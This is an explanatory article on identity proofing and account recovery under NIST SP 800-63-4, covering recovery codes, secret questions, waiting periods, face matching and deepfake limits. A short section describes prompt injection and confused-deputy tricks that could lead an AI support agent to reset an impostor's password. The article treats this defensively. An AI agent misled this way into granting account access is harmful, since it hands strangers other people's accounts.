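# Securing AI Systems That Take Part in Identity Verification and Account Recovery

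## How online services check identity, and where AI takes part

An online service that keeps a person's money, messages or records has to check remotely whether whoever asks for them is that person. Banks, social networks, employers and government agencies do this through several separate checks over the life of an account. AI now does part of this work. It compares faces, inspects photographs of passports, estimates how suspicious a login looks and, on some services, talks with locked-out users and changes their accounts for them.

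People in the field use the same words for different checks. The *Glossary* from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) opens with a warning that many of the terms lack a single, consistent definition. The differences between the checks are easiest to see in one person's use of one service.

### From sign-up to a lost phone

Ines, a retired teacher, opens an account with an online pension service, which asks her to photograph her driving licence and record a few seconds of video of her face. This is identity proofing, which establishes that a person is who they claim to be in the real world, usually from documents and a face image. Following NIST's *Digital Identity Model*, the provider collects enough detail to tell Ines apart from anyone it might confuse her with, then checks that the licence is genuine and its details accurate. It must also confirm that the person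 in front of the camera is the licence's owner, a step that NIST calls verification and keeps separate from checking the document. The provider needs both checks because a stolen licence can pass the document check, and a forged licence with the forger's own photograph can pass the face comparison.

Once Ines has passed, the service creates her account. She chooses a password and sets up a passkey, a cryptographic key that she unlocks with a fingerprint, her face or her phone's PIN. The password and passkey are authenticators, which she will use to log in, and attaching them to her account is called binding. NIST's *B.5 Authenticator Lifecycle Management*, from an earlier revision of the agency's guidelines, calls for a strong link between binding and proofing. Without that link, somebody else's phone could be bound to Ines's proven identity.

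When she logs in the next morning, authentication checks that the person logging in controls the credentials already tied to the account. The service does not investigate who she is again. Until the check succeeds, she is a claimant, someone asking for access who may or may not be the account holder. Her grandson would also pass if he had her phone and knew its PIN. Services make impersonation harder by requiring different factors (something the user knows, has or is), though NIST points out that a password plus a PIN is still one factor, since the user knows both.

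Authorization is the decision whether an authenticated party may perform a particular action. After the same login, a customer might ask to read last month's pension statement or to redirect the pension to a new bank account, and a careful service will ask for fresh proof of identity before it redirects the payments.

Ines then loses her phone, and with it her passkey and her means of receiving login codes by text message. Account recovery restores access for a user who has lost the credentials needed to log in. Ines might enter a recovery code that she printed at sign-up, receive a code at a recovery address (an email address, phone number or postal address that the service has already verified for her account), or go through identity proofing again. Whichever route she takes, the service normally finishes by binding a new authenticator to her account, here a passkey on her replacement phone.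 From then on, whoever holds that phone can log in like any ordinary user.

If a service sends login codes by text message or phone call, NIST's *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements* treats changing the registered number as binding a new authenticator. A user who asks to "update my phone number" is therefore asking for a new way to authenticate, even though the request looks clerical.

### Why recovery attracts attackers

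Account recovery lets in people who cannot log in, and attackers may be among them. For that reason, Saxe (2021) argues in *Account Recovery (v3)* that a recovery route must be at least as secure as the normal login. His family held shares through an online portal that did not meet this standard. He could never remember the password, so each year he went through recovery by giving his mother-in-law's maiden name and his wife's date of birth. Because those answers were enough to get in, a longer password would not have made the account more secure. The portal also did not make him set a new password or notify the account holder.

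The underlying rule is a minimum. An attacker facing a login page, an email reset and a telephone help desk picks whichever is easiest, so the account is exactly as secure as its easiest way in:

security of the account = min(login, recovery route 1, recovery route 2, …)

An account is only as secure as the weakest way to get into it. Adding a passkey to the login therefore doesn't make the account more secure if a recovery route was already weaker than the login. Adding another recovery route can make the account less secure but never more secure, whether that route is a telephone line or a conversational AI assistant.

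Services keep easy recovery routes open because strict ones lock out real account owners. Saxe describes a three-way trade-off between privacy, security and continuity of access, and no single balance suits every service. His bank restores access to customers who visit a branch with government identification. This gives up privacy, but fraud is much harder to carry out at scale in person than online. Reddit, the discussion site, asks for far less personal information, but a user who loses the password, login devices and backup codes loses the account permanently. NIST's guidance for the earlier revision had already identified account recovery as a common weak point.

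### The NIST guidelines and their assurance levels

The strength of an identity check should depend on the harm an impostor could do. *Digital Identity Guidelines* (Temoshok, Proud-Madruga et al., 2025), known as SP 800-63-4, sets out NIST's scheme for matching the strength of a check to that harm. NIST released the final version in July 2025, after almost four years of work and nearly 6,000 public comments, to replace a 2017 revision.

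The NIST guidelines bind US federal agencies, except for national security systems. Companies and state, local and tribal governments may use them voluntarily. A social network that handles account recovery differently therefore breaks no NIST rule, but the guidelines still provide a standard for judging its process.

An assurance level measures how strong an identity check or login is. Identity proofing and authentication each have a scale from 1 to 3. Federation, in which one service accepts a login performed at another, has a separate scale. The table summarizes Temoshok and colleagues' descriptions of the proofing and authentication levels.

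| Level | Identity proofing | Authentication |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Checks core details against credible sources and links them to the applicant; aims to limit attacks that scale easily | One factor is enough; gives basic confidence that the claimant controls an authenticator on the account |
| 2 | Demands more evidence and more rigorous checks; aims to limit targeted attacks, basic forgery and basic social engineering | Two distinct factors, with a phishing-resistant option on offer |
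| 3 | Adds an on-site session with a trained agent and the collection of at least one biometric | A cryptographic key that cannot leave its device, with phishing resistance compulsory |

An agency first considers how much damage would follow if an intruder got in as a given kind of user. Limited damage points to level 1, serious damage to level 2, and severe or catastrophic damage to level 3. The agency may then adjust the result and must document its reasons. Proofing and authentication can require different levels. For example, a low-stakes service that displays personal information may need only light proofing but level 2 authentication. Ines's pension account would probably call for level 2 proofing, since Temoshok and colleagues give the ability to change a direct-deposit destination as a mark of that level. Level 3 proofing requires a trained person in the same place as the applicant,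 so a fully automated selfie check cannot meet it.

### Three jobs for AI

Temoshok and colleagues list the main uses of AI in identity systems as improving biometric matching, automating the validation of evidence, detecting fraud and helping users through chatbots. These uses amount to three jobs, which fail in different ways.

When Ines records her video, a model may measure how closely her face matches the photograph on the licence, look for signs of tampering in the document, or try to tell a live face from a fake one. Attackers try to defeat these checks with presentation attacks, in which they show the camera something false, such as a mask, a photograph or a screen, and with injection attacks, in which they bypass the real camera and feed forged images or video into the data stream.

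A model that checks identity can make two kinds of error. A false acceptance admits the wrong person, as when a phone unlocks for its owner's sister. A false rejection turns away the right person, as when the phone fails to recognize its owner in a winter scarf. For face comparison, engineers report the false match rate, which is the share of comparisons between different people that the system wrongly accepts, and the false non-match rate, which is the share of comparisons between images of the same person that it wrongly rejects. The system accepts a pair of images when their similarity exceeds a threshold, so raising the threshold lowers the false match rate but increases the false non-match rate.

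Other models give each login or recovery request a risk score, a number estimating how likely the request is to be hostile, based on signals such as device and location. These signals describe the circumstances of the request, not who made it, so the score can be wrong. Ines could get a high score for logging in on a new phone in a foreign city, and a thief using her old tablet in her home could get a low one.

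AI's newest role is as a support agent, a language model that converses with users and can call functions that read or change accounts. Each request by the model to run a function in another system is a tool call. People can also trick the help-desk workers who have long done this work by telephone, but a language model has an additional weakness. It receives its operator's instructions and the user's words as one body of text, and nothing in that text reliably marks whose words carry authority. Prompt injection is text that makes the model follow an outsider's instructions instead of its operator's. This text may be in a chat message or in a file that the user uploads.

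A support agent can also go wrong without any injected text. It can become a confused deputy, a program tricked into using its own privileges for someone who lacks them. A hotel receptionist makes the same mistake by using a master key to open a room for a stranger who claims to have lost the key. The lock works correctly, but it cannot detect whom the receptionist is opening it for. An agent with permission to reset any user's password has similar power, and a false claim alone may be enough to misdirect it.

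Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has combined evidence checks, risk signals and a support agent in account recovery. Its announcement *Making it Easier to Access Account Support on Facebook and Instagram* (4 December 2025) describes an optional selfie video for verifying identity, better recognition of a user's usual device and familiar locations, and an AI support assistant that Meta was then testing on Facebook. On 19 March 2026, Meta began releasing the assistant, which can reset passwords, more widely. It also reported that it had started offering the assistant to people who could not log in, in selected cases in the United States and Canada.

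Meta also claimed that the relative success rate of hacked-account recovery in those two countries had risen by more than 30 percent during 2025, and that new account hacks had fallen by more than 30 percent worldwide over the past year. Meta gives no starting success rate, so a relative rise of 30 percent could mean a move from 10 percent of owners to 13 percent, or from 60 percent to 78 percent. It also doesn't report how often recovery admitted the wrong person, which is the error that matters most for security. Both figures predate the assistant's wide release, so they don't show how safely it handles accounts.

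### Informing, deciding and executing

AI systems that do the same task can differ in how much authority their output carries. Suppose a face model wrongly finds a match between Ines's licence and a video of someone else. If the model only informs a decision, a help-desk worker sees the result alongside the rest of the case and may notice that the request came from an unfamiliar device a day after somebody changed the phone number. If the model makes the decision, the other evidence is not considered, although a separate system still has to carry out the decision and can delay it or send Ines a warning. If the model also carries out the decision, the mistaken match leads it to add a stranger's passkey to her account.

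The error is the same in each case, but each successive case leaves fewer places where a person or another system could catch it, and the damage becomes harder to undo. A clerk can disregard a bad score, but a bad binding leaves the attacker logged in as Ines, who must then go through recovery herself and argue against someone who holds working credentials for her account.

An AI system meant only to inform a worker's decision can end up making it, without anyone having chosen this, if the worker approves every case that shows a green light. AI can also act on accounts directly, as it already does at Meta, which reports that its security systems block suspicious logins. Blocking access is a lesser power than granting it, because a wrongful block usually causes the owner delay and trouble, whereas a wrongful password reset can make her lose the account.

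On its product page, Meta advertises that the assistant can "take action for you", and lists resetting a password, setting up two-factor authentication and changing contact information. Setting up two-factor authentication binds an authenticator to the account, and NIST also counts changing a phone number that receives login codes as binding one. A logged-in user makes these requests from an authenticated session, but a locked-out user has no such session, so a tool call on that user's behalf can rely only on whatever recovery checks the service has made.

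NIST's glossary distinguishes people's roles in identity proofing by how much they may decide. A process assistant, such as a translator, takes no part in decisions, a proofing agent makes limited ones, and a trusted referee handles applicants who cannot meet the normal requirements. NIST has no equivalent set of roles for software. Temoshok and colleagues require organisations to document and disclose their uses of AI, share information about training data and test results, and assess privacy risks; they also recommend NIST's separate framework for managing AI risk. NIST's *Introduction* adds that the guidelines do not explicitly address access to programming interfaces on a person's behalf, which is close to what an AI support agent does when it changes an account at a user's request. The AI requirements apply equally to a face matcher that returns a number and an agent that resets passwords,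 and none of them limits what either may do to an account.

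## The checks that account recovery must not skip

A locked-out user cannot complete a normal login, so account recovery needs another way to verify their identity. In SP 800-63B-4, the authentication volume of NIST's guidelines, Temoshok and colleagues specify what proof a user may offer, how much proof each kind of account requires and whom the service must notify.

Temoshok and colleagues define recovery more narrowly than everyday usage does. If Ines forgets her password but still has her passkey, she can log in with the passkey and choose a new password, which they treat as binding a new authenticator. Recovery begins when she can no longer log in at the assurance level she needs. To make recovery less common, services must let users bind several authenticators and should encourage them to keep at least two.

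### Four methods of recovery

Temoshok and colleagues recognize three kinds of recovery code, as well as repeated identity proofing. The codes differ in who holds them and how long they stay valid.

| Method | What the claimant provides | Minimum code length | Maximum lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saved recovery code | A code that the user printed or wrote down in advance | 64 random bits | Until first use or replacement |
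| Issued recovery code | A code that the service sends to a recovery address on the account | Six random digits | 10 minutes by text or voice; 24 hours by email; 21 days by post within the contiguous United States, 30 days beyond it |
| Recovery contact | A code that the service sends to a trusted person whom the user named in advance | Six random digits | As for issued codes, plus up to 24 hours |
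| Repeated identity proofing | Identity evidence, a new face image or both | None | None |

A saved code may go unused for years, so it should be much longer than a code that expires in ten minutes. The service keeps only a hash of it, the output of a one-way function, so a thief who copies the database cannot read the codes directly. Once Ines has used her code, the service must cancel it and give her another.

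Codes sent to recovery contacts get extra time because the contact has to pass them on. The method depends on users remembering whom they chose. *We've Disabled MFA for You* (Amft, Krause and colleagues, 2023) describes an earlier laboratory study in which 17 of 19 participants recovered their accounts through trusted people, but some participants forgot whom they had named. Temoshok and colleagues recommend reminding users every year to review their recovery contacts.

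A service that repeats identity proofing must be as rigorous as it was the first time, and must confirm that the claimant's identity is consistent with the account. If it didn't confirm this, a thief could present his own driving licence, pass every document and face check, and receive access to Ines's pension. If the service has kept a usable face image or a good copy of her licence, it is allowed to repeat only the step of comparing the claimant with that evidence. Recovery then depends on a face check, which forged video may defeat.

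### How much evidence each account needs

An account that can reach only level 1 authentication needs one recovery code of any kind. For an account that can reach level 2, the claimant must complete one of three things:

- provide two recovery codes obtained by different methods;
- provide one recovery code and log in with a single-factor authenticator still on the account, such as a password;
- repeat identity proofing, if the account holder went through it originally.

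The first option requires two codes obtained by "different methods." A printed code and an emailed code meet this requirement, but an emailed code and a texted code do not, because those are both issued codes.

For an account that can reach level 3 authentication, the recovery rule depends on the level at which the service first proved the owner's identity. After level 3 proofing, the service must compare the claimant's biometric with the one it collected at the original on-site session. After level 1 or level 2 proofing, the level 2 recovery rules apply, so a user can regain access to an account with a phishing-resistant login by typing two codes. A fake website can trick the user into revealing those codes, so the account loses some of the protection its login provides.

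### What a code sent to an address proves

Suppose someone contacts the pension service, gives Ines's name, says she has changed email provider and asks for a recovery code at the new address. The service sends a six-digit code, and the claimant repeats it correctly. This shows that the claimant can read mail at that address, but the service still has no evidence that the address is connected to Ines.

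An issued code supports a recovery only when two facts hold together:

claimant controls the address + address belongs to the account holder → claimant is probably the account holder

Returning the code shows that the claimant can receive messages at the address. The service must confirm that the address belongs to the account holder from its own records, made when the account holder was logged in or had just passed identity proofing. If the claimant supplies the address during recovery, the service has only the claimant's word that it belongs to the account holder. A longer code, a shorter lifetime or a stricter limit on guesses won't help, because these only make it harder to return the code without receiving it.

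Temoshok and colleagues write that the service sends the code to a "claimant-chosen address". In context, this means that the claimant chooses among recovery addresses the account holder already maintains, but a careless designer could misread the phrase.

When a user adds a recovery address that the service did not check during identity proofing, the service must send a confirmation code there, with the same properties as a recovery code. It may store the address only after the user returns the code correctly. This catches typing errors and stops a user from registering somebody else's inbox. But because the two kinds of code look identical, a system that records only "code correct" cannot distinguish a claimant who has confirmed a new address from one who has shown a connection to the account.

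The rule for binding a new authenticator supplies the missing connection, because it requires a login first:

required login level = min(highest level the account can reach now, highest level at which the new authenticator will be used)

Adding a level 2 passkey to an account that already supports level 2 login requires a level 2 login. If the account has only a password, a level 1 login is enough, since the owner has no stronger way to log in.

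The passage on new recovery addresses requires a confirmation code but doesn't specify a login level. A service would be unwise to accept a weaker login for adding an address than for binding a new authenticator. Otherwise, anyone who adds a recovery address after a weak login can later request a code there, use it towards recovery and bind a new passkey without meeting the stronger login requirement.

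### Notices to the account holder

Impostors sometimes pass even correctly performed checks, so the service must tell the account holder about every recovery and every new authenticator. Temoshok and colleagues require services to support at least two notification addresses for each account. If the account holder went through identity proofing, the service must have validated at least one of them during that process. Notices go to all of the account's notification addresses except postal ones, and must explain how to respond if the recipient did not make the change.

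Notification by post is slower and costs more, but it is compulsory in three cases: when the account has no other kind of notification address, when someone recovers a level 3 account, and when the only other notification address is the one that received the recovery code. In the last case, an attacker who had broken into Ines's email could read the code and delete the warning, but a letter would still reach her.

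These notices are useless if the attacker can replace the notification addresses first. Temoshok and colleagues recommend letting users update those addresses after a level 2 login, or a level 1 login if the account supports nothing higher.

### A worked example: a password and a passkey

Ines's account has a password and a passkey that she unlocks with her fingerprint. The passkey combines something she has with something she is, so it is enough by itself for level 2 login. The service also has her email address and phone number, and she keeps a printed recovery code at home.

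Whether Ines is locked out when she loses her phone depends on whether her passkey was synchronized. *A Catalog of User Authentication Patterns* (2026) lists the removal of credential recovery as a benefit of passkeys, but warns that a user who loses the device loses the credentials on it. Synchronizing passkeys through a platform such as iCloud or Google Password Manager avoids this loss but makes the user depend on that platform. If Ines's passkey was synchronized, she can restore it to a new phone without contacting the pension service. The service's security then depends partly on how the platform recovers its own accounts.

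We assume that her passkey existed only on the lost phone. Her account can be in one of five states: logged out; password accepted, which is a level 1 login; logged in at level 2; recovery approved, in which the claimant may only bind a new authenticator; and disputed, in which someone has reported the activity as fraudulent. The table applies the NIST rules to moves between these states. The disputed state is a design choice that builds on NIST's permission to suspend suspect authenticators.

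| From | To | Evidence for the move |
|---|---|---|
| Logged out | Password accepted | The correct password |
| Logged out | Logged in at level 2 | The passkey, unlocked with a fingerprint |
| Logged in at level 2 | Logged in at level 2, with another authenticator or a new password | The existing level 2 login; the service notifies all required addresses |
| Password accepted | Recovery approved | One recovery code: saved, issued to a stored address or sent through a recovery contact |
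| Logged out | Recovery approved | Two recovery codes from different methods, or repeated proofing that matches the account |
| Recovery approved | Logged out, with a new passkey bound | Possession of the new passkey; the service cancels the lost one and notifies all required addresses |
| Any other state | Disputed | A fraud report from someone who holds one authenticator or answers at a stored contact address |
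| Disputed | Logged in at level 2 | A level 2 login with an authenticator that the service has not suspended |

Ines remembers her password and can read her email on a tablet. She enters the password, then the code sent to her stored email address, and creates a passkey on her replacement phone. If she had forgotten the password too, she would need both her printed code and the emailed one, or would have to repeat identity proofing.

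The table deliberately omits two actions. A claimant who has entered only the password cannot bind a passkey, because binding one requires a level 2 login. A claimant who is logged out, or whose recovery the service has just approved, cannot add a recovery address. Ordinary code can enforce both prohibitions, regardless of what a support agent believes about the claimant.

Reporting a loss takes less evidence than regaining access. Ines can report her phone stolen with one authentication factor, and the service must then promptly suspend or cancel the passkey on it. Temoshok and colleagues reason that leaving a compromised authenticator active usually does more harm than cancelling a safe one by mistake.

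If Ines had still been logged in on her tablet at level 2, she could have added the new phone without account recovery. The service would show a binding code on one device for her to enter on the other. This code must contain at least 112 random bits, or 40 if she also enters her account identifier on the new phone. It works once and expires within ten minutes, and the service must not email it. An attacker could still trick her into entering a code that binds the attacker's device.

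#### The chance of guessing a six-digit code

Temoshok and colleagues allow at most 100 consecutive failed attempts with a given authenticator on one account, and apply the same limit to recovery codes. There are one million six-digit codes, so an attacker who makes 100 different guesses at a single code succeeds with probability

100 / 1,000,000 = 1 / 10,000 = 0.01 percent

For a 64-bit saved code, the corresponding chance is 100 / 2⁶⁴, or about 5 in a billion billion. The limit of 100 is a maximum, and a service that allowed only five guesses would reduce the chance for a six-digit code to 1 in 200,000.

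A one in 10,000 risk is small for Ines but not for a service with millions of users. An attacker who used all 100 guesses on each of 10,000 accounts would get into one on average, with about a 63 percent chance of getting into at least one. The service therefore needs controls that detect the same attacker trying many accounts, as well as limits on each account.

The service must also keep its count of failed attempts when it sends a replacement code. If it reset the count with each new code and issued one every ten minutes, an attacker could make 100 guesses at each of 144 codes a day, with a 1.4 percent chance of success in one day and about 35 percent over 30 days. Temoshok and colleagues also permit increasing delays after failed attempts, from 30 seconds up to an hour, which slow the attacker without immediately disabling the owner's authenticator.

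### Why secret questions fail

Secret questions assume that the account holder knows something a stranger does not. Bonneau, Caron and colleagues (2015) tested that assumption on data from Google in *Secrets, Lies, and Account Recovery*. According to their conference slides, the security analysis covered hundreds of millions of answers, and the analysis of whether users could remember their answers used about 11 million recovery claims from 2013.

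Many answers to security questions were easy to guess because many people share them. Bursztein and Caron (2015) report in *New Research*, their summary for Google's security blog, that the single guess "pizza" gave an attacker a 19.7 percent chance of naming an English-speaking user's favourite food. Ten guesses gave a 39 percent chance of finding a Korean-speaking user's city of birth. The single guess at a favourite food was almost 2,000 times as likely to succeed as 100 guesses at a six-digit code.

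Meanwhile, 40 percent of English-speaking account holders in the United States could not recall the answers to their own security questions when they needed them. The same group succeeded with texted codes more than 80 percent of the time and with emailed codes nearly 75 percent of the time. Answers that looked harder to guess were also harder to remember. Users recalled a library card number only 22 percent of the time and a frequent flyer number 9 percent. Some answers also change, and Help Net Security's *Account recovery via secret questions is a bad idea* reports that success with the favourite-food question fell from 74 percent after one month to 47 percent after a year.

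Bonneau and colleagues found that giving false answers to security questions made the answers less secure overall. Users did this to make their answers harder to guess, but they tended to choose the same false answers as other users.

Asking more questions does not solve the problem. Bursztein and Caron calculated that if a service asked for both a user's city of birth and father's middle name, an attacker's chance of success within ten guesses would fall to 1 percent, but the owner's chance of recalling both answers would fall to 59 percent. These figures are close to the products of the rates for each question, as they would be if knowing one answer made the other no easier to find. A relative or former partner may well know both, so the 1 percent figure understates the danger from people close to the account holder.

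Google never let anyone recover an account with only a correct answer to a secret question. Bonneau and colleagues still saw some value in secret questions when combined with other signals. The portal Saxe's family used had no second check.

### What services accept in practice

Few services now list secret questions as a way to recover from a lost login factor. Amft and colleagues examined the help pages of 1,303 websites with multi-factor login and found only 16 that did. The most common methods were contacting support, on 38 percent of sites, and backup codes, on 35 percent. A quarter of the sites published no recovery instructions.

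To see how recovery worked in practice, Amft and colleagues created accounts on 71 sites in August and September 2022, turned on multi-factor login and tried to get back in a week later without the second factor. Where a site offered no automated recovery, they told its support staff that they had lost a backpack containing their phone and wallet. They regained 37 accounts, lost 30 and were still waiting for an answer about the other four when they submitted the paper.

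Access to the associated email inbox was enough for 26 of the 37 recovered accounts. Four sites restored access immediately, without asking for anything more. Ten accepted details about the account, such as its creation date, the user's address or the usual internet provider. These details have the same weakness as secret questions, and an intruder could find some of them in the inbox. On two business-oriented sites, support asked the account's owner to approve the request, but the researcher was the only user, so the approval message went to the inbox that had sent the request.

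Many sites also ignored their own safeguards. Most of the accounts had a usable recovery method on file, usually backup codes, but only ten of the 71 sites mentioned it. One of those sites turned off multi-factor login after the researchers replied that they had lost the backup codes too. Nine sites had warned during setup that they would not restore access, but later did.

These results come from a varied but unrepresentative selection of sites and from new accounts with little in them. Some support staff cited the lack of activity as a reason to be lenient. The researchers were the real owners, so the study measures which evidence services accepted, not how often attackers succeed. Thirteen of the lost accounts were on sites that asked for identity documents or similar records, which the researchers declined to provide.

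NIST's rules allow a level 2 account to be recovered with one issued code, which can be sent by email, together with a working password. But the password adds protection only if the service refuses to reset it by email alone. Otherwise, someone who controls the inbox can get both the recovery code and a new password. When the user has lost every authenticator, the NIST rules prevent this by requiring a second kind of code or repeated identity proofing to restore a level 2 account.

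### Waiting periods and the right to cancel

A service can also delay a change and warn the account holder, who may then cancel it. If an attacker passes the recovery checks with probability *p*, and the owner sees the warning and cancels in time with probability *q*, the chance of a takeover is

*p* × (1 − *q*)

If nine in ten owners responded to the warnings in time, the delay would prevent nine in ten of the takeovers that got past the other checks. If the attacker controlled the only address that received warnings, the delay would prevent none of them. Three of the sites in Amft and colleagues' study used delays of 3 to 14 days and sent several warnings to the account's email address.

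Microsoft uses a longer delay. According to its help page *What does "Scheduled for removal" mean?*, a verification method stays active for 30 days after a user removes it, and the owner can cancel the removal. An attacker who gets into an account therefore cannot immediately delete the owner's phone number. An older help page, *What does “Security info change is still pending” mean?*, describes a 30-day restriction on an account when someone replaces all its contact details. Microsoft sends its warnings to the original details, so someone who controls only the new ones cannot intercept them.

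In *How to cancel an unauthorized ‘security info replacement’?* (2024), a user of Microsoft's support forum reproduced a warning that their account's security information would be replaced. It named the proposed new address and gave the date of the change, 29 June. Anyone who still had access to the old contact details could use them to skip the wait, and a separate link let the owner report an attack. The user had received a similar message on 30 May, 30 days before the change, and the second arrived on 13 June. The delay mainly affects people who cannot show that they control the old contact details, including attackers and owners who have lost access to all of them.

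Apple offers a delayed route when users cannot reset a password with a trusted device or other recovery factors. Apple's *How to use account recovery*, as reproduced on its user forum, warns that the process may take "several days or longer" and acknowledges the inconvenience. In another forum thread, *Apple ID recovery shows 6-day timer and no SMS received*, a contributor gives unofficial examples of 3, 6 and 27 days and says support staff cannot shorten the wait. A fixed delay would prevent an attacker from talking a sympathetic help-desk worker into waiving it.

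Delay can do considerable harm to a locked-out owner. During Microsoft's 30-day restricted state, users can generally still read email and open ordinary files, but they cannot change their password or update their card details. Users who had turned on two-factor verification lose access to those services too. A month without access to a pension account could mean a missed payment or an uncorrected bank detail, and without a route of appeal, Ines could not speed up the process.

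A 30-day delay may also help a thief if it keeps Ines's stolen phone active as a verification method after she asks to remove it. NIST calls for prompt suspension of a compromised authenticator, so a service can suspend the phone immediately and delay only its permanent removal. Long delays make the most sense for changes that would lock out the existing owner, especially when the claimant has offered only weak evidence. They are harder to justify when Ines has provided her password and a code sent to a stored address, and has received notices elsewhere.

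### Recovery through a provider's agent

Besides the four standard methods, Temoshok and colleagues allow a service to offer its own, such as "interaction with a CSP agent". A CSP, or credential service provider, is the organisation that maintains the account and its authenticators. The provider must base any such method on a risk analysis and document it.

The passage does not specify whether the agent must be a person, what evidence the agent may accept or how low the risk must be. A provider could therefore propose an AI support agent under this clause. The provider must still support at least one of the four standard methods and notify the account holder, as it must for every recovery.

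The rules are less clear about how far the agent may depart from the standard evidence. On one reading, a documented risk analysis lets the agent use entirely different evidence. A stricter reading fits the mandatory wording better, because the rules for level 2 accounts require the claimant to complete one of the three listed options, and conversation with an agent is not among them. On that reading, an AI agent may explain the options, send a code to a stored address and guide Ines through binding a new passkey, but may not accept a convincing story in place of a code. This also keeps the optional route from becoming the easiest way for an attacker to take over the account.

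Microsoft forbids its support agents to send password reset links or to access or change account details, and directs users who cannot sign in to a separate sign-in helper. Even a claimant who completely deceives an agent therefore cannot get a password reset through the conversation. Meta's AI support assistant can reset passwords itself, so the checks on resets must work even if a claimant has already persuaded the assistant.

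## Face matching, document checks and forged video

Suppose Ines has lost her phone, forgotten her password and mislaid her printed recovery code. The pension service can still restore her access by having her use her new phone to repeat the licence photograph and face video from sign-up. Software then has to judge images sent over the internet from a device new to the service.

SP 800-63A-4 (Temoshok et al.), the identity proofing volume of NIST's guidelines, sets minimum standards for this software. Sections 3.11 to 3.14 cover face comparison, document inspection and forged media.

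### One remote check, step by step

To check a licence, the service must first photograph it during the session and look for signs that a physical card is in front of the camera. These steps make it harder to use a doctored copy, but they don't prove that a real camera produced the images.

Next, software compares the licence with the known appearance of genuine ones. If the card has a barcode or machine-readable zone, the software must also compare its data with the printed text, which catches a forger who alters only the printed date of birth. A pass is evidence that the licence is genuine, but not that the claimant owns it.

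Face comparison connects the licence to the claimant. A neural network converts each face image into an embedding, a list of numbers that places similar faces close together. Developers train the network on many images, so that two pictures of one person produce similar lists even when the lighting or hairstyle differs. A common measure of the similarity between two embeddings, *a* and *b*, is the cosine of the angle between them:

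similarity = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| × |*b*|)

Real embeddings usually contain hundreds of numbers, but this example uses two. If Ines's licence photograph gives (0.6, 0.8) and her selfie gives (0.8, 0.6), both lists have length 1 and their similarity is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.96. A stranger's selfie that gives (1, 0) scores 0.6 against the same licence. With a threshold of 0.9, the system accepts Ines and rejects the stranger.

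The score measures only likeness, so a photograph of Ines can score highly, as can a good deepfake, a video that AI has generated or altered to show her face. Raising the threshold doesn't stop either attack. The service therefore also checks for a live person, which engineers call presentation attack detection or liveness detection. Passive systems examine an image or video after capture, while active ones prompt the user to blink or turn their head.

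To catch injection attacks, which bypass the camera, the service also checks the device and analyses the images for traces of forgery.

| Step | What a pass supports | What it leaves open | Limit in SP 800-63A-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capture | The images arrived during this session | Whether a real camera took them | No numerical limit |
| Document inspection | The licence looks genuine and its data agree | Whether the claimant is its owner | Accepts at most 10% of forgeries; rejects at most 10% of genuine documents |
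| Face comparison | The two images show similar faces | Whether either image is genuine | False match rate of 1 in 10,000 or better; false non-match rate of 1 in 100 or better |
| Test for a live person | The camera saw a live face | Whether the video came from that camera | Accepts fewer than 7% of impostors' presentation attacks |
| Test for forged media | The software found no sign of forgery it knows | Whether the forgery is of a new kind | No numerical limit; the provider must measure and document its errors |

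Finally, the service makes a decision, which should require a pass at every step because averaging the scores would let a strong result make up for a failed one. A deepfake of Ines may sometimes match her licence photo better than her own face does, so a high face score should never override a failed liveness test.

A session can pass every step and still help an attacker. NIST's *Threats and Security Considerations* describes someone who gives identity evidence to an attacker posing as a prospective employer. Image analysis can't detect this because the document and the face are both real, and the applicant has misunderstood the purpose of the check. NIST's countermeasures include sending a notice to a validated address and having staff who can recognize signs of coercion.

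### The limits applied to a million requests

Suppose a service receives 1,000,000 recovery requests, of which 5,000 come from attackers and 995,000 from account owners. The table shows what happens if its software only just meets each limit.

| Error | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The face comparison rejects an owner | 995,000 × 1/100 | 9,950 owners |
| The face comparison accepts an attacker using a random face | 5,000 × 1/10,000 | 0.5 attackers |
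| The system accepts a presentation attack | 5,000 × 0.07 | up to 350 attackers |
| The document inspection rejects a genuine document | 995,000 × 0.1 | 99,500 owners |
| The document inspection accepts a forgery | 5,000 × 0.1 | 500 attackers |

The second and third rows both describe 5,000 attackers, but one group succeeds 700 times as often as the other. The false match rate applies only to impostors who show the camera their own face without trying to imitate the victim. In the authentication volume, SP 800-63B-4, Temoshok and colleagues warn that the rate "does not account for active impersonation attacks". A vendor's advertised false match rate of one in a million therefore doesn't measure how well the system resists masks or deepfakes.

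Most of the people the face system rejects are genuine owners, because owners far outnumber attackers. If all 5,000 attackers use presentation attacks, the system rejects 4,650 of them and 9,950 owners. Owners therefore make up about two thirds of the rejections, so a failed face check is weak evidence of fraud. If only 500 of the million requests were hostile, that share would rise to about 96 percent.

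Document inspection rejects far more owners than face comparison does. If errors in the two steps were independent, an owner would pass both with probability 0.9 × 0.99 = 0.891, and the service would turn away about 108,000 owners. That figure leaves out owners who fail the liveness test. The NIST guidelines limit how often that test may accept an attack, but not how often it may reject a user.

A service may also search an applicant's face against everyone it has already enrolled, to find people who hold accounts under several names. Temoshok and colleagues allow at most one false match per 1,000 searches. They require a person to review any match before the service refuses enrolment because of it, since the software may have found the applicant's twin.

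#### The limit on differences between groups

An average error rate can hide the fact that a system fails one group of users much more often than the rest. Temoshok and colleagues therefore require performance for each demographic group to be no more than 25 percent worse than for the whole population. If the overall false non-match rate is 1 percent, no group's rate may exceed 1.25 percent. The service must consider sex, age and skin tone where they affect performance, and use one fixed threshold for everyone.

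Checking this rule takes a large test. For a group whose true error rate is 1 percent, the standard error of a measurement on *n* people is

√(0.01 × 0.99 / *n*)

A test needs about 6,300 people from that group alone for the gap between 1 and 1.25 percent to equal two standard errors. A test with a few hundred older women could reveal a severe failure, but it couldn't show that a system met the 25 percent limit.

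*A large-scale study of performance and equity of commercial remote identity verification* (2024) tested whole products, which is closer to what users experience. Volunteers used their own phones to photograph their identity cards and faces for each of five commercial products, in random order, without learning whether they had passed. The study had 3,991 test subjects, according to a summary by the Digital Government Hub, and two of the five products treated the demographic groups equitably while two did not.

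### Repeated attempts

The calculation so far gives each attacker one try. If each try succeeds with probability 0.07 and the outcomes are independent, the chance of at least one success in ten tries is

1 − 0.93¹⁰ ≈ 0.52, or 52 percent

At that rate, about 2,600 of the 5,000 attackers would get in instead of 350. Three tries would give each attacker a 20 percent chance of getting in.

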